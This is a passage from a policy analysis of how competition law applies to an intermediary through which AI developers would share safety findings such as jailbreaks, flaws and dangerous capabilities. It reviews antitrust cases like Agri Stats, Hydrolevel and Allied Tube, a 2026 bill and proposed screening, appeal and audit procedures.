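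European Union law reaches further in one respect, because Article 101 of the EU's founding treaty covers "concerted practices" as well as agreements. Courts presume that a company which receives a rival's plans and stays in the market has taken them into account. Intermediaries can be liable too. AC-Treuhand, a Swiss consultancy, organised meetings for a cartel of plastics-additive makers. The European Commission fined it €348,000, and in 2015 the EU's highest court upheld the decision even though AC-Treuhand sold no additives. Companies can defend an agreement by proving that it brings benefits which consumers share.

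### The safe harbour that disappeared

For years American companies could follow a simple recipe. The Justice Department and the FTC promised not to challenge a survey of prices or wages, except in extraordinary circumstances, if a third party ran it and it met these conditions:

- The data were more than three months old.
- At least five companies contributed to each published figure.
- No company accounted for more than 25% of any figure.
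- Nobody could identify a particular company's data from the results.

The agencies wrote these rules for health care in the 1990s, but other industries relied on them too. They work badly for an industry with three to six leading companies, as an example with hypothetical shares shows.

| Developers contributing | Share of the figure (%) | At least five? | None above 25%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 34, 33, 33 | No | No |
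| 4 | 25, 25, 25, 25 | No | Yes |
| 5 | 20, 20, 20, 20, 20 | Yes | Yes |
| 5 | 40, 25, 15, 12, 8 | Yes | No |
| 6 | 24, 20, 18, 16, 12, 10 | Yes | Yes |
| 6 | 30, 20, 15, 15, 10, 10 | Yes | No |

Three or four developers could never qualify, and five or six would qualify only if their shares of the total were fairly even. A figure could pass in one quarter and fail in the next. If the intermediary then withheld it, the members would learn that one of them had more than 25 percent of the total. Even a figure that passed the numerical tests could let someone work out one company's number by subtraction.

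An intermediary would have needed this safe harbour for statistics such as spending on computing or the pay of safety researchers. It didn't suit warnings about attacks, because many would be out of date by the time they were three months old. But such warnings reveal little about prices or wages, and falling outside the safe harbour did not in itself make an exchange illegal.

Both agencies withdrew the health-care statements in 2023. In December 2024 they also withdrew their 2000 general guidelines on collaboration between competitors. Those guidelines had included a safety zone for joint research where at least three other independent efforts could compete with it. Two AI developers studying a safety problem together might have qualified. A project that included all six members of the Frontier Model Forum would have needed three comparable competitors outside the project to qualify.

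In February 2026 the FTC and the Justice Department opened a joint inquiry into replacement guidance, including on information sharing. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said the 2024 withdrawal had "left millions of businesses in the dark". The agencies initially asked for comments by 24 April. In July the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) described the agencies as still updating the guidelines, and no new version seems to have appeared by early December.

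American Action Forum's *Guidance on Business Collaborations* (2026), a Washington think tank's submission to the inquiry, asks the agencies to set a minimum number of contributors, a maximum share for each, or both. Even a generous new rule would probably not help three developers that want to compare costs. The submission also asks what an intermediary may do commercially with the raw data it collects, which would matter to an AI broker that also sold consulting or insurance.

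### How Agri Stats helped its members raise prices

The most important recent case about an intermediary concerns Agri Stats, an Indiana data company that took figures on prices, output and costs directly from meat processors' accounting systems. It converted them to a common format and returned them in detailed reports and at meetings, according to the Justice Department. *Attorney General Ellison resolves antitrust lawsuit with Agri Stats* (2026), from the Minnesota Attorney General's Office, adds that the reports came out weekly and monthly and ran to hundreds of pages. The participating processors accounted for more than 90% of American broiler chicken sales, 80% of pork sales and 90% of turkey sales.

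The Justice Department and six states sued Agri Stats in 2023, alleging that it had only "loosely anonymized" the data, so processors could often tell whose figures they were reading. But even a fully anonymous average can help push prices up. Suppose five processors charge $1.90, $2.00, $2.05, $2.10 and $2.20 a pound for the same cut of meat, and a report tells them only that the average is $2.05. The two cheapest raise their prices to the average and the others do nothing, so the average rises to $2.09. After the next report, the three cheapest raise their prices to the new average, which pushes it past $2.11, even though no processor has learned a rival's price or promised anything.

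Marc Rysman, an economist hired by the government side, found evidence of this pattern in chicken. Processors were much more likely to raise a price that Agri Stats showed to be low than to cut one that it showed to be high. Agri Stats suspended its pork and turkey programmes in 2019 after a private lawsuit, which let Rysman also study what happened when reporting stopped. Prices of both fell, as did bacon prices after a separate bacon programme ended in 2018.

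Agri Stats replied that its reports didn't disclose actual prices or volumes, that they resembled ordinary benchmarking studies, and that the government had no empirical evidence of price rises or output cuts across the whole market. The judge declined to end the case on those grounds. But the two sides settled on 7 May 2026, eleven days before trial was due to start, so no court has tested Rysman's analysis or ruled that Agri Stats broke the law.

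Processors had to contribute data to get reports, a policy known as "give to get", and Agri Stats refused to sell the reports to restaurants, grocers and food distributors. A processor therefore negotiated with a detailed picture of the market, and its customer had none. The settlement deals with this imbalance as well as with the data. Its main terms, as the Justice Department and WilmerHale's *DOJ, States Reach Significant Settlement in Agri Stats Information Sharing Antitrust Litigation* describe them, are:

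- Agri Stats must stop selling its sales reports and providing non-public prices.
- It may not report output, costs or pay for an individual company or plant.
- It may not say which processors contributed, or how many, and may not rank them. It can report many industry figures only by quartile.
- Data must be at least 45 days old on average, and data that reflect production decisions at least 90 days old.
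- It must offer nearly all its reports to any interested American buyer on fair terms.
- A monitor will check compliance for up to seven years, and the settlement lasts up to ten.

A subsidiary may keep selling the less detailed price reports it already offers to everyone. The settlement needs a judge's approval after a 60-day public comment period, and no approval has been publicly reported so far. A separate settlement between Agri Stats and consumers was awaiting final approval in August (Martin, 2026, *Agri Stats Settlement Targets Poultry Market Reforms*).

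If an AI exchange shared information only with contributors, members would have a reason to contribute. But Agri Stats had the same rule, and the government counted it as part of the harm. The remedy in that case was selling to anyone, which would be reckless with a collection of working jailbreaks. An AI intermediary could publish its statistics to everyone and restrict attack details to people who can fix the flaws.

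Averages could also do harm in the opposite direction. Suppose three developers test new models for 12, 8 and 4 weeks before release, and an intermediary publishes the average of 8 to embarrass the one that tests least. The most careful developer may decide that 8 weeks is enough. The average would then fall to 6.7, giving both developers that test for 8 weeks a reason to shorten their testing.

### The exchange that the agencies welcomed

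Companies have had much less legal trouble over sharing information about cyberattacks. In 2014 some were holding back because their lawyers had warned them about antitrust. That April the Justice Department and the FTC said in a statement that antitrust was not, and should not be, "a roadblock to legitimate cybersecurity information sharing". They reasoned that sharing threat information was highly unlikely to reduce competition because such information is usually very technical and quite unlike prices or business plans. Brookings' *With AI, we need both competition and safety* (2024) quotes the statement.

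The statement couldn't bind states or private plaintiffs, and companies were still unsure whether sharing was legal. Congress passed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act 20 months later, in December 2015. The Act lets private companies exchange signs of an attack, or ways to defend against it, for a cybersecurity purpose without violating antitrust law. It does not protect price-fixing, or exchanges of customer lists and future competitive plans. Just Security suggests that the Act may hardly have changed what was legal, and that it helped mainly by reassuring companies. Congress set the Act to expire, and it lapsed for about six weeks in autumn 2025 before a temporary renewal, so an intermediary that depends on such a law needs a plan for when it expires.

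The 2015 Act plainly covers some AI information, such as the network address of someone trying to steal a model. A jailbreak probably fits the Act less well, and a discovery that a model can help make a pathogen is hardly a cyber threat. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, sees some merit in the argument that the Act's existing wording covers research shared between AI developers, but recommends that Congress make this explicit.

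### Which AI exchanges are safe

No court has ruled on a safety exchange between AI developers. The older cases and the cybersecurity precedent suggest roughly the following.

| What the intermediary passes on | Likely position | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws and repairs | Mostly safe | Technical, and each developer decides how to respond |
| Threat data, such as suspicious accounts | Mostly safe, unless members agree on a response | Resembles the information cleared in 2014, but may identify customers |
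| Test results for released models | Fairly safe | Rivals can run the tests themselves |
| Test results for unreleased models | Doubtful | They reveal what a rival may soon sell |
| Release dates | Dangerous | They are future business plans |
| Joint delays | Most dangerous | They resemble a limit on output |

Sharing threat data can quickly become legally risky. If developers share information about a suspected distiller and then agree that all of them will close its accounts, they have jointly refused to serve a customer, and courts sometimes treat such boycotts as illegal in themselves.

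Results for unreleased models are the hardest to classify, because the same fact is both a safety warning and commercial news. An intermediary could reduce the legal risk by leaving out the developer's name, the score and the launch date. It might tell only safety staff, and say just that at least one model in development now gives serious help with a certain kind of weapon. Members would still learn something about their competitors, but a court applying the rule of reason would see a narrow disclosure with a clear safety purpose. That seems defensible, though a cautious lawyer might still advise against it.

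Sharing release dates seldom helps anyone make a model safer, but sharing repair dates can. If one flaw affects five companies' models, they have a good reason to agree not to publish it until each has had time to fix its own model. The intermediary can arrange this without anyone mentioning upcoming products.

### Why a joint delay is the hardest case

An intermediary could be most useful for arranging a delay. When a test finds a dangerous capability, every developer near that level might stop until someone has worked out how to contain it. The researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed four versions of such a scheme, and Felstead assessed the legal risk of each.

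1. Each developer decides for itself, under public pressure. This carries little risk, because there is no agreement.
2. The developers sign a contract to stop when any model fails. A court could well treat this as a limit on output, illegal in itself.
3. Each developer signs a separate contract with the same auditor, which tests every model and tells the others to stop when one fails. The risk is lower but real, because one company's failed test still halts its rivals' work.
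4. A law requires developers to stop. This carries no antitrust risk, because a company that obeys a law isn't conspiring with anyone.

The version with a shared auditor is closest to an honest broker, but it also resembles a hub-and-spoke conspiracy. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) thinks that an independent auditor and objective tests would help the developers argue that the rule of reason should apply. But to make a delay work, the developers need commitments, a duty to notify one another, verification, and some consequence for cheating. Felstead points out that a plaintiff could use each of these to prove that a binding agreement existed.

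The rule of reason might not protect them either. In 1978 the National Society of Professional Engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court called this "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had already decided that competition is good, so a court could not accept that it was too dangerous for one profession. AI developers could answer that an AI disaster would mostly harm people who never bought anything from them. Felstead allows that a court might be more lenient for that reason, but relying on this would be risky.

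*Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Scripps News, September 2026) reports private plaintiffs' claim that the four companies coordinated to slow AI development, potentially harming paid subscribers. The plaintiffs will have to show more than parallel behaviour, because courts don't treat that alone as an agreement. Their lawyers would ask early on for an intermediary's minutes and messages.

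### Does legal doubt really deter safety work?

Just Security argues that antitrust concerns discourage AI developers from collaborating. Employees of leading developers often say in private that their lawyers' antitrust worries are a central reason they don't collaborate more. The usual remedies are slow. A company can ask the Justice Department whether it currently intends to challenge a plan, but the answer, called a "business review letter", often takes months. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act guarantees that courts will judge registered joint research under the rule of reason, and it limits damages to actual losses. But it suits formal contracts better than an urgent call between researchers, and Felstead notes that it excludes agreements to restrict output.

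There are reasons to discount some of this. A company that doesn't want to help its rivals can blame its lawyers, and the employees' remarks are off the record. Frontier Model Forum members already exchange jailbreaks under current law. Evan Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that developers have more room for joint safety work than the debate over an exemption suggests. The department can also move faster, as it did during the COVID-19 pandemic, when it cleared several joint efforts to supply medicines and protective equipment and promised answers within seven days of receiving the information it needed.

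The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, consulted antitrust experts for *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026). Most opposed a formal exemption, though many wanted guidance from the antitrust agencies. One warned of a "long history of industry collaborations setting anticompetitive standards under color of safety". Another objected to weighing safety against competition at all, arguing that the agencies have no expertise in safety and might next have to weigh other social goals.

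The deterrent effect is probably weak for jailbreaks, which members already exchange, and strong for unreleased models and joint responses. Guidance on sharing jailbreaks would mostly save lawyers' fees. Federal agency guidance on joint delays would still leave states and private plaintiffs free to sue, so only Congress could give firm protection.

### Cover for a cartel

Others worry that developers will use safety as a cover for restricting competition. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a deliberate slowdown of AI development and for permission to coordinate it. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) reported that Ferguson responded within days. Without naming Anthropic, he said "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption together. He argued that regulation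 keeps new companies out, and an exemption then lets the existing ones stop competing with each other. In October the Trump administration dismissed the companies' bid as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

This suspicion is reasonable whether or not Amodei is sincere. A slowdown would cut the developers' spending and protect whoever is ahead, which are the usual benefits of a cartel. It might also prevent a disaster. An outsider who saw only the agreement couldn't tell which purpose the companies had in mind, so it matters what evidence triggers a delay, how long it lasts, and who can end it.

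### Who is kept out

An exchange can also harm competition by leaving companies out, as critics complained about Anthropic's Project Glasswing. Anthropic limited access to its Mythos model to a group of more than 40 companies that maintain important software, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the security firm CrowdStrike. The companies could use the model to find and repair weaknesses in their own systems, and they would also share information and best practices with each other.

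Madhavi Singh, writing in ProMarket, a University of Chicago publication on competition policy, argued that this could break Section 1. Google could secure its browser before rival browser makers got the same chance, and CrowdStrike gained an advantage over smaller security firms. OpenAI and Meta were not among the partners, and nobody had explained how Anthropic chose them. Singh also feared that the group's best practices would become industry standards that newcomers couldn't meet. She recalled that OpenAI had once withheld GPT-2 as too dangerous, and that the predicted harm did not follow its release.

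The partners do gain an advantage, but the legal claim depends on who chose them. A single company can normally decide whom to supply, so if Anthropic alone picked the partners, there was no joint refusal to deal, even if the choice was unfair. If Google and the others helped decide to keep their competitors out, the risk would be much greater, but Singh doesn't show that they did. Either way, the exchange among the partners is an agreement, and Singh's proposed remedy, a business review letter that limits the scope and length of the arrangement, seems sensible.

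The classic ruling on exclusion is *Associated Press v. United States* (1945). The Associated Press was a news-gathering cooperative of more than 1,200 newspapers. Its by-laws barred members from selling their news to outsiders and made joining easy for most papers but hard for competitors of existing members. A new morning paper in Chicago would have had to pay more than $400,000 and win a vote of the members. The Supreme Court found that these rules broke the Sherman Act, even though other news agencies existed. The cooperative could still choose its members, but it could not count competition with existing members against an applicant.

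In 1985, the Supreme Court held in *Northwest Wholesale Stationers* that expelling a company from a cooperative isn't automatically illegal unless the group has market power or controls something rivals need to compete. A small exchange of jailbreaks may not meet that test, but an exchange among six developers might if they hold most of the market and know about attacks that nobody else does.

So an AI intermediary can require applicants to store dangerous information securely and employ people who can use it. It should publish those conditions and apply them to SpaceXAI as it would to a company that competes with none of its members. It can also forbid members to pass jailbreaks to outsiders, and it has a better reason to do so than the newspapers had. But when a flaw affects an outsider's model, warning the outsider would be safer, legally and otherwise.

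### The bill of July 2026

On 23 July 2026, two senators and two members of the House, from both parties, introduced the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act. It builds on the 2015 cybersecurity law, and Just Security, whose writers contributed to it, sets out its contents. It would protect companies that share information, help each other, or coordinate a delay in developing or releasing AI, in order to address six kinds of risk:

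- Theft or weaponisation of AI, including by distillation, by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran, where this seriously threatens national security.
- Help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapons.
- Certain serious dangers to critical infrastructure.
- A substantial loss of people's ability to oversee AI or switch it off.
- AI that improves itself in a way that creates one of these dangers.
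- Weaknesses that allow unauthorised access, if this creates one of these dangers or one of the four countries is behind it.

The safeguards are stricter than those in the older law. A company would have to prove that it acted in good faith and exclusively to address a listed risk. It would need internal controls on other uses of what it received, much like an information boundary. Companies would have to notify the Justice Department before a coordinated delay. The department could ask a court to stop conduct that violated antitrust law or was likely to make the risk worse, even if the companies meant well.

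The burden of proof may weaken the bill's main benefit. A company that has to prove its defence can still spend years in court before it wins, and its lawyers already worry about that. The word "exclusively" adds to the doubt, because nearly every delay also saves money or gives a late product time to catch up, and a plaintiff would look for an e-mail that mentioned either. Loosening the test would make the bill more useful to honest companies, but it would also help dishonest companies. Congress could reasonably use the simpler wording of 2015 for exchanges of flaws and threat data, where collusion is less likely, and keep the strict test for delays.

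The office of Senator Banks, who is one of the bill's sponsors, published an endorsement from the Software & Information Industry Association, a trade group (Office of Senator Banks, 2026). Supporters also tried to add an exemption to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported in September that senators had at one stage secured a narrow exemption there. Neither measure appears to have become law by early December 2026. If Congress doesn't pass the July bill before its session ends in early January 2027, the bill will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

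## Who decides whether a piece of information may be shared

Competition law clearly forbids some exchanges and clearly allows others, but many of the reports that developers would want to send fall in between. An intermediary has to rule on those one at a time, so it decides for itself what information it may share. A member that loses a close ruling will seldom agree with it, so its decision to stay probably depends on whether it thinks the procedure was fair.

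### From submission to audit

The Frontier Model Forum has published three categories of information that its members may exchange and nine uses they may make of it, but no procedure for disputed cases. The members' private agreement may contain one. A fair procedure would go roughly like this:

1. The sender submits the finding with evidence that others can check, lists the models it believes are affected, and marks anything it considers commercially sensitive.
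2. A screener with no stake in any member decides whether the report falls inside the boundary and what to cut.
3. The screener attaches a label that states who may receive the report, what they may use it for, and when the permission ends.
4. The intermediary releases the report to named people, not to companies in general.
5. Each recipient records who opened the report and what they changed because of it.
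6. The sender, a recipient or any company the report concerns can appeal to people who took no part in the first decision.
7. An outside auditor checks the rulings and the records of use.

The screener needs to have no stake because honest people with a stake will set different thresholds for sharing information. Suppose releasing a warning would cause its sender a competitive loss of 5 and has some chance of preventing a public harm of 50. A screener who weighs everyone's losses equally will release it if that chance is above 10%. An employee of the sender who gives the public harm a fifth of its weight will release it only if the chance is above 50%. A rival's employee, who counts the sender's loss as a gain, will release it however small the chance is.

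Such a screener won't be easy to find, because anyone who can judge a report about a frontier model has probably worked for a developer or would like to. The intermediary could hire screeners for fixed terms, bar them from working for a member for a year afterwards, and have two of them read each report.

The label should restrict how information is used as well as who may read it. Cybersecurity teams often mark messages with the Traffic Light Protocol, a colour code in which red means that only the people addressed may read the message. The colours don't restrict what those readers do with it. A label for a jailbreak might allow only safeguards staff at the six members to see and use it, only for repairing and testing their own models, and only for 90 days.

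The record of use is a weaker protection. It would show that a product manager had opened a file meant for the safety team, but not that a safety researcher had mentioned the contents over lunch.

If the screener wrongly withholds a report, the appeal panel can release it two days later, but nobody can recall a report that five competitors have read. An appeal against release should therefore normally delay the release for a short fixed time, perhaps 48 hours. The exception is a report of an attack that somebody is already using, because two days may be too long to wait. Members could also appeal simply to stall, so the panel should be able to charge them for hopeless appeals.

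The auditor can look for favouritism by comparing the intermediary's rulings across developers, but there will be few rulings to compare. Suppose the intermediary grants 8 of A's 10 requests to withhold information and only 4 of B's 10. A screener who treated both alike would produce a gap at least that wide about one time in six, so the gap is weak evidence of bias. The auditor would learn more by removing the names from a sample of old cases, giving them to a second screener, and comparing the second screener's rulings with the originals.

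### Clean teams and people who cannot unlearn

A clean team is a small group that may see a rival's sensitive information but may not do work where it could use that information commercially. Companies that plan to merge use clean teams because each needs to know what it is getting, but the deal may collapse and leave them competing. FTC staff have recommended clean teams and third-party consultants for this purpose. K&L Gates' *FTC Offers Advice on Avoiding Violations in Pre-Merger Negotiations and Due Diligence* (2018) describes the team as company staff who are not involved in activities like pricing, sales or choosing customers.

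Legal guidance on JD Supra also recommends that outside lawyers vet the team's members and that the team not save files where colleagues can open them. If the team has to report to business staff, it should hide names, combine figures and have lawyers review the result. The guidance cites the FTC's 2013 case against Bosley, a hair-replacement company that the agency accused of illegally exchanging sensitive business information.

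The restrictions on a merger team end when the deal closes, because the two companies no longer have to hide anything from each other. Kramer Levin's *Practical Pointers for Pre-Merger Information Exchange in Transactions Between Competitors* quotes FTC staff as saying that the companies are still independent businesses until then. AI developers that exchange safety information, however, will go on competing indefinitely.

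Safety findings are also harder to keep confidential than prices. A price list can stay in a locked folder, and few people could recite it a year later. But a researcher who reads that a rival removed a dangerous behaviour by reordering its training data will remember the idea, and may later propose something similar without recalling where it came from. Even news that a rival's method failed is valuable, because it saves the reader from trying it. The people best able to understand a safety report are also often those who could use it to build something.

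An AI clean team would therefore have to restrict its members' work as well as their access to files. Members would do no capability research while on the team or for some months afterwards. They would give their colleagues a repair or a test without explaining why it works. The company would also need dated notes of its own research to show that it already had an idea when a rival's report arrived.

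The waiting period can end before people forget what they read, since a finding that is valuable in January may be common knowledge by September. But even nine months away from capability research could damage a career, and good researchers may refuse or ask for a lot of money. A large developer can spare five people for this, but a start-up with twelve researchers would lose more than 40% of them. The intermediary could let small members use an outside contractor as their clean team. An AI model could also do some of the reading, since it can start each report with no memory of the last one.

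### Four hard cases

A clean team limits who learns a piece of information, but the intermediary still has to decide whether anyone should learn it. Granting or refusing any of the requests below would help some developers and hurt others.

| Information | Who gains if the intermediary shares it | Who gains if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| A dangerous capability that reveals an unreleased model | Rivals, which learn what is coming, and the public if another developer is close behind | The sender, which keeps its plans secret |
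| Test data that fixes a safety gap and improves the product | Recipients and their users | The developer that paid for the data |
| A training method that serves both safety and capability | Developers that are behind | The inventor |
| A flaw that a member wants to keep quiet until its own release | Other affected developers and their users | The member, which can launch as the safe choice |

The rule has to specify how dangerous a capability must be to justify a warning, which details the intermediary shares first, and when it shares the rest. The intermediary could send the test without the result. Suppose developer A finds that its unreleased model can guide a novice through part of making a pathogen. The screener confirms A's evidence, and the intermediary then asks the other members to run the same test on their own models in development. They learn that somebody thought the test was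 worth running, but not who it was or how any other model performed.

The sender also gives up less by disclosing when the warning is most useful. If two rivals are weeks away from the capability, they need the warning, and they would soon have learned most of what it reveals from their own models. A warning sent when no rival is within a year of the capability does little for safety and gives away a lot. The intermediary won't know how close rivals are unless members privately give it their test results. It should also require evidence from the sender, because a developer could otherwise invent a danger to make its rivals hesitate.

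The same use of test data can be both proper and commercial. Suppose developer A has 5,000 chemistry questions, each marked as dangerous or harmless. If a rival trains its model on them, the model will refuse more of the dangerous questions and stop refusing harmless ones, which the rival's customers in the drug industry will like. The Forum's permitted uses seem to cover this. The rule should explicitly allow such side benefits, since nobody could police a ban, but should limit use of the data to repairing a named safety gap.

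The terms of sharing should also specify whether recipients may train on the data or only test with it. A model trained on the test questions will do well on them whether or not it is safer. The intermediary could release 4,000 questions for training and keep 1,000 to check whether the fix worked. It could also split the cost of the questions among its members. If A spent $240,000 producing them and each of the six members, including A, bears $40,000, the other five reimburse A a total of $200,000.

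Training methods are harder to classify as safety or capability work. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, came partly out of safety research and then helped make chatbots commercially successful. The screener could ask for measurements instead of relying on the inventor's label. A method that cuts harmful answers from 8% to 2% and raises a coding score from 60 to 61 is mostly a safety method, while one that cuts harmful answers from 8% to 7% and raises the coding score from 60 to 70 is mostly a capability method.

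Many methods will fall between safety and capability work, so the rule needs a default. Probably the inventor should decide whether to share them. Compulsory sharing would give developers a reason to avoid looking for such methods or to describe them as pure capability work. An inventor willing to share could publish the method, which would be fairer to non-members than circulating it only inside the exchange, but would speed up everybody's capability research.

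In the last case, C finds a flaw that also affects four rivals and asks the intermediary to say nothing for eight weeks, until C launches a repaired model. If attackers have a 5% chance of finding the flaw each week, they have about a 34% chance over eight weeks, compared with 10% over two. The rule should distinguish between keeping the flaw from the public, which gives everyone time to make repairs, and keeping it from the other members, which mostly protects C's launch. Google's Project Zero, which looks for flaws in software, tells the software's maker about a flaw immediately but normally waits 90 days before publishing it.

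When a member reports a flaw, the intermediary should tell the other affected members at once and set a maximum delay before anyone tells the public. It should accept unfinished repairs as a reason for delay, but not an upcoming launch, and it should end the delay as soon as anyone sees an attack that uses the flaw. If the flaw exists only in one developer's unreleased model, that developer can reasonably keep it to itself.

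### A competitor that helped write the ruling

Technical standards bodies have long made rulings that help one company and hurt another, and some companies have abused their procedures. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) publishes a safety code for boilers, which 46 states had adopted by the time the U.S. Supreme Court decided *American Society of Mechanical Engineers, Inc. v. Hydrolevel Corp* (1982). For decades, McDonnell & Miller had dominated the market for a device that cuts off a boiler's fuel when the water runs low. A newer company, Hydrolevel, sold a version with a short time delay, so that bubbling water wouldn't set it off by accident. In early 1971, Hydrolevel won an important customer from McDonnell & Miller.

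John James, a vice president of McDonnell & Miller, was also vice chairman of the ASME subcommittee that interpreted the relevant part of the code. James and the subcommittee's chairman, T. R. Hardin, drafted a letter to ask ASME whether a device with a time delay met the code. ASME forwarded the letter to Hardin, who wrote the answer alone. An ASME employee signed the answer without checking it and sent it on the society's stationery. Hardin had in effect declared Hydrolevel's device unsafe, and McDonnell & Miller's salesmen used his answer to discourage customers from buying it.

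Hydrolevel complained, and in 1972 ASME conceded that the code did not forbid time delays. But customers stayed wary, and Hydrolevel eventually sold its assets for salvage value. After a newspaper reported the affair in 1974, ASME investigated and cleared its officials without discovering that James had helped write the question. His role came out in 1975, when he testified to a Senate subcommittee. McDonnell & Miller evidently valued the connection, since one of its executives had recommended retaining James for his skill in getting code-making bodies to "legislate" in favour of its products.

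McDonnell & Miller settled for $725,000 and Hardin's employer, an insurance company, for $75,000. ASME fought on. It had gained nothing from the scheme, but the Supreme Court held it liable by six votes to three because only ASME could take systematic steps to prevent such abuse. According to Texas A&M University's *American Society Of Mechanical Engineering (ASME) Versus Hydrolevel Corp*, a second trial set the damages at $1.1 million, which the law tripled to $3.3 million, and the case settled for $4.75 million with lawyers' fees in dispute. That was about 40% of ASME's annual budget and would exceed the Frontier Model Forum's 2025 revenue.

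The obvious reform is recusal, where anyone with an interest in a case takes no part in deciding it. Recusal has to cover drafting as well as voting. When the subcommittee considered Hydrolevel's complaint, James stayed out of the discussion but then helped write the reply. Texas A&M University reports that ASME afterwards required at least five people to review each interpretation, up from two. ASME also began publishing its answers, told recipients they could appeal, and made staff and volunteers sign conflict-of-interest statements.

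Justice Powell objected in dissent that ASME received 20,000 to 30,000 questions a year about the boiler code alone, and might stop answering them to protect itself. Assigning five reviewers to each of 25,000 questions would mean 125,000 reviews a year. An AI exchange with a few hundred reports could more easily assign five reviewers to each, except when a report is urgent.

### A vote that cost $100,000

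The National Fire Protection Association publishes an electrical code that many American states and cities adopt as law. In 1980 one of its expert panels approved a proposal to allow plastic conduit, the tubing that carries wires through a building. Almost all conduit was steel at the time. A lawyer in the case told the U.S. Supreme Court that the proposal still needed a simple majority at the annual meeting, where anyone who had been a member for 30 days could vote.

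Allied Tube & Conduit, the country's largest maker of steel conduit, and its allies recruited 230 people, including a sales director's wife, to join the association and vote against the proposal. The steel companies spent more than $100,000 on the recruits' fees and attendance, and group leaders directed them with walkie-talkies and hand signals. The proposal lost by 394 votes to 390. If all 230 recruits voted against it, the other voters favoured it by 390 to 164. The association's board rejected an appeal, finding that the steel companies had circumvented its rules but not broken them.

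A jury awarded the plastic manufacturer, Indian Head, $3.8 million for lost profits, which antitrust law triples to $11.4 million. Allied claimed immunity, arguing that its real aim was to influence the governments that adopt the code. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected that claim in *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988), and added that obeying an association's rules is no excuse if the rules lack safeguards against members with a financial interest.

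The jury also found that Allied had acted partly from a genuine belief that plastic conduit was unsafe. The fear that it would give off toxic fumes in a high-rise fire had some scientific basis, though the association approved the conduit for low buildings in 1984 and for all buildings in 1987. A developer that votes to call a rival's method unsafe may likewise be both sincere and self-interested, so a rule against bad motives wouldn't help much.

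Balanced voting would do more, because it prevents people with the same interest from deciding a case alone. A panel of nine might have three members from developers, three independent researchers and three people who represent customers and the public. The developers would need at least two outside votes to win. Panel members should also have to give written reasons, since none of the steel companies' recruits spoke at the meeting to explain their opposition.

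### The patents behind a memory standard

JEDEC, an electronics industry body, sets standards for computer memory chips. Rambus, a company that licenses memory designs, joined JEDEC in 1992 and left in 1996. From 1999, Rambus told manufacturers that JEDEC's standards used four technologies covered by Rambus patents, and asked for royalties. Manufacturers could not easily avoid paying, because about 90% of memory production came to follow those standards.

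The FTC decided in 2006 that Rambus had deceived JEDEC, a standards body, by hiding its patent interests. It later capped Rambus's royalties at 0.25% for chips that followed JEDEC's older standard and 0.5% for those that followed the newer one, and banned royalties on both after three years.

A federal appeals court set the order aside in 2008, in a judgment that WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, has published. The court found that the FTC had not shown that JEDEC would have chosen other technologies if it had known about the patents. JEDEC might only have lost the chance to bargain for lower royalties, which the court held would not by itself be an antitrust violation. The court also suggested that limiting royalties would reduce competition from other technologies, since high prices attract competitors. *Rambus Ruling Overturned*, a commentary on the judgment, called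 this a startling misunderstanding. The criticism seems fair, because a manufacturer that has designed its products around a standard cannot easily switch.

The Supreme Court declined to review the case in 2009, as Tallman notes in a law-journal article. The European Commission pursued its own case, and that December it accepted a five-year promise from Rambus to charge nothing for the two standards and at most 1.5% for later ones.

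The American appeals court also doubted that Rambus had broken any of JEDEC's rules. JEDEC's manual told participants to reveal patents and pending patents, but it did not mention amendments that a company was still drafting, and witnesses disagreed about whether the duty covered them. The court said that competitors who have to give up trade secrets should have clear rules about what to disclose, when, how and to whom.

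An AI exchange could require a member that proposes a shared test or safeguard to declare certain interests in writing before anyone votes, including a patent on the proposal, a product based on it, or an unreleased model that would do unusually well on the test. Gekker and colleagues similarly disclosed that three of them worked for Irregular, a company that sells security testing to AI developers and could profit from several of their recommendations. The peer reviewers received the full disclosure before reading the paper and had to assess whether those interests had influenced it. A screener could assess an interested member's proposal in the same way.

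### When the injured company never finds out

The companies in these disputes could defend themselves because the facts eventually became public. Hydrolevel heard about the letter from a former customer, Indian Head could count the votes, and Rambus had to reveal its patents to collect royalties on them. Standards bodies also publish their standards, so a company can check a ruling against the text.

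An AI exchange has good reasons to keep most of its rulings secret, but secrecy also hides abuse. Suppose its members conclude from one-sided evidence that an outsider's model is unsafe, and quietly advise their largest customers not to use it. The outsider would lose business without knowing why, so it couldn't appeal the ruling.

The procedure therefore can't rely on injured companies to complain. Within 30 days of a ruling, the intermediary could notify any company whose product the ruling concerns. The notice would explain the ruling and invite a reply, but leave out the sender's name and any working attack. The auditor could have the right to contact an injured company directly, even if the intermediary objects.

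The intermediary could also publish short summaries of its rulings after a year, when most of the jailbreaks involved would probably have stopped working. Knowledge of how to make a pathogen remains dangerous, so rulings about it might have to stay secret much longer, with the auditor as the only outside check.

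## Conflicts of interest in funding, board seats and shareholdings

In most industry bodies, the members pay the staff and usually fill the board as well. For an intermediary, the staff would include the screeners who make its secret rulings and the auditor who checks them. A conflict of interest arises when someone who owes a duty to all the members also stands to gain or lose by favouring one of them. That person can favour a member without breaking a rule, because every rulebook leaves some decisions to judgement.

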